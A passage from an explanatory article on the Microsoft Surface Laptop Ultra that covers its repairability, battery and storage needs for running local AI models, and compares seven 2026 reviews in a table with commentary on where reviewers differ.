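Other repairs are harder. Microsoft soldered the remaining USB-C ports to the main circuit board, and replacing that board, the screen or the touchpad takes a lot of work. To fix a broken keyboard, the owner has to take apart nearly the whole laptop and replace the entire top of the case.

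The battery and storage drive are easy to replace, and they are among the parts that heavy users of local AI are most likely to need to replace. Someone who empties the battery every working day puts it through about 250 charge cycles a year. Laptop batteries typically keep about 80% of their capacity after 500 to 1,000 cycles, so this owner might want a new one after two to four years. Storage can also run out quickly. Hanson notes that Windows takes up around 100 GB of the basic laptop's 512 GB, and a 120B AI model needs another 60 GB or more. The owner can fit a larger drive in a few minutes.

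### The verdicts

Four of the seven reviews below, including *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* (Bowden, 2026), appeared on October 16, the day the first laptops shipped.

| Review | Date in 2026 | Main praise | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr, Gizmodo | October 16 | Combines power and portability, and stays fast on battery | Price of the top model, software problems |
| Freedman, Tom's Hardware | October 16 | Design, screen and speed with AI models | Offers little to people who don't run AI models |
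| Bowden, Windows Central | October 16 | Serious competition for the MacBook Pro | Just short of being the best alternative to it |
| Tom's Guide | October 16 | Large memory, local AI and graphics | Battery life and CPU speed behind Apple's |
| Hellard, IT Pro | November 2 | Multi-core speed, build and screen | Battery life and single-core speed |
| Hardawar, Engadget | November 13 | The most powerful Surface yet, with a beautiful design | Still behind Apple |
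| Hanson, TechRadar | November 21 | Design, local AI and graphics | Price, battery life and narrow appeal |

Barr gave the Ultra 4 out of 5 and an Editor's Choice award, and wrote that it "may be my favorite laptop I've used all year". Tom's Guide gave it a "Recommended" badge, but Hanson called it difficult to recommend.

Barr and Hanson disagree less than they seem to. Hanson thinks the Ultra would be a waste of money for most people, but sees a lot to like for a creative professional who needs a powerful GPU and uses many local AI tools. Barr enjoyed experimenting with local models, but would not advise spending nearly $6,000 just to run an AI agent. Hanson was writing for a broad range of laptop buyers, while Barr's review reads more like advice for enthusiasts who already want a machine like this.

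How much Freedman's main complaint matters also depends on the buyer, since a developer who will install CUDA tools on the first day will hardly miss new Windows features. Udinmwen (2026) compared the early reviews in *'It's a beast, but not at everything'* and similarly concluded that the laptop meets expectations, but that its buyers need to be keen on local AI.

Reviewers were also divided over whether the Ultra is a rival to the MacBook Pro. Bowden considered it close to the best alternative, and Tom's Guide called it "a completely different species of laptop". For someone who wants a fast, well-built computer with long battery life, the MacBook Pro is the obvious comparison, and the Ultra usually loses. The comparison matters less to people who need Nvidia's software, since no MacBook can run CUDA programs on its own GPU.

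Reviewers also disagreed about gaming. Tom's Guide described the Ultra's gaming as "almost desktop-class", while Tom's Hardware did not consider gaming one of its strengths. Tom's Guide was writing about switching from a MacBook Pro, which runs far fewer games. Many Tom's Hardware readers build or buy gaming PCs, and they can get faster ones for less money.

Some of the praise for local AI may not apply to the cheaper versions with less memory, since Barr and Bowden both tested laptops that cost about $6,000.
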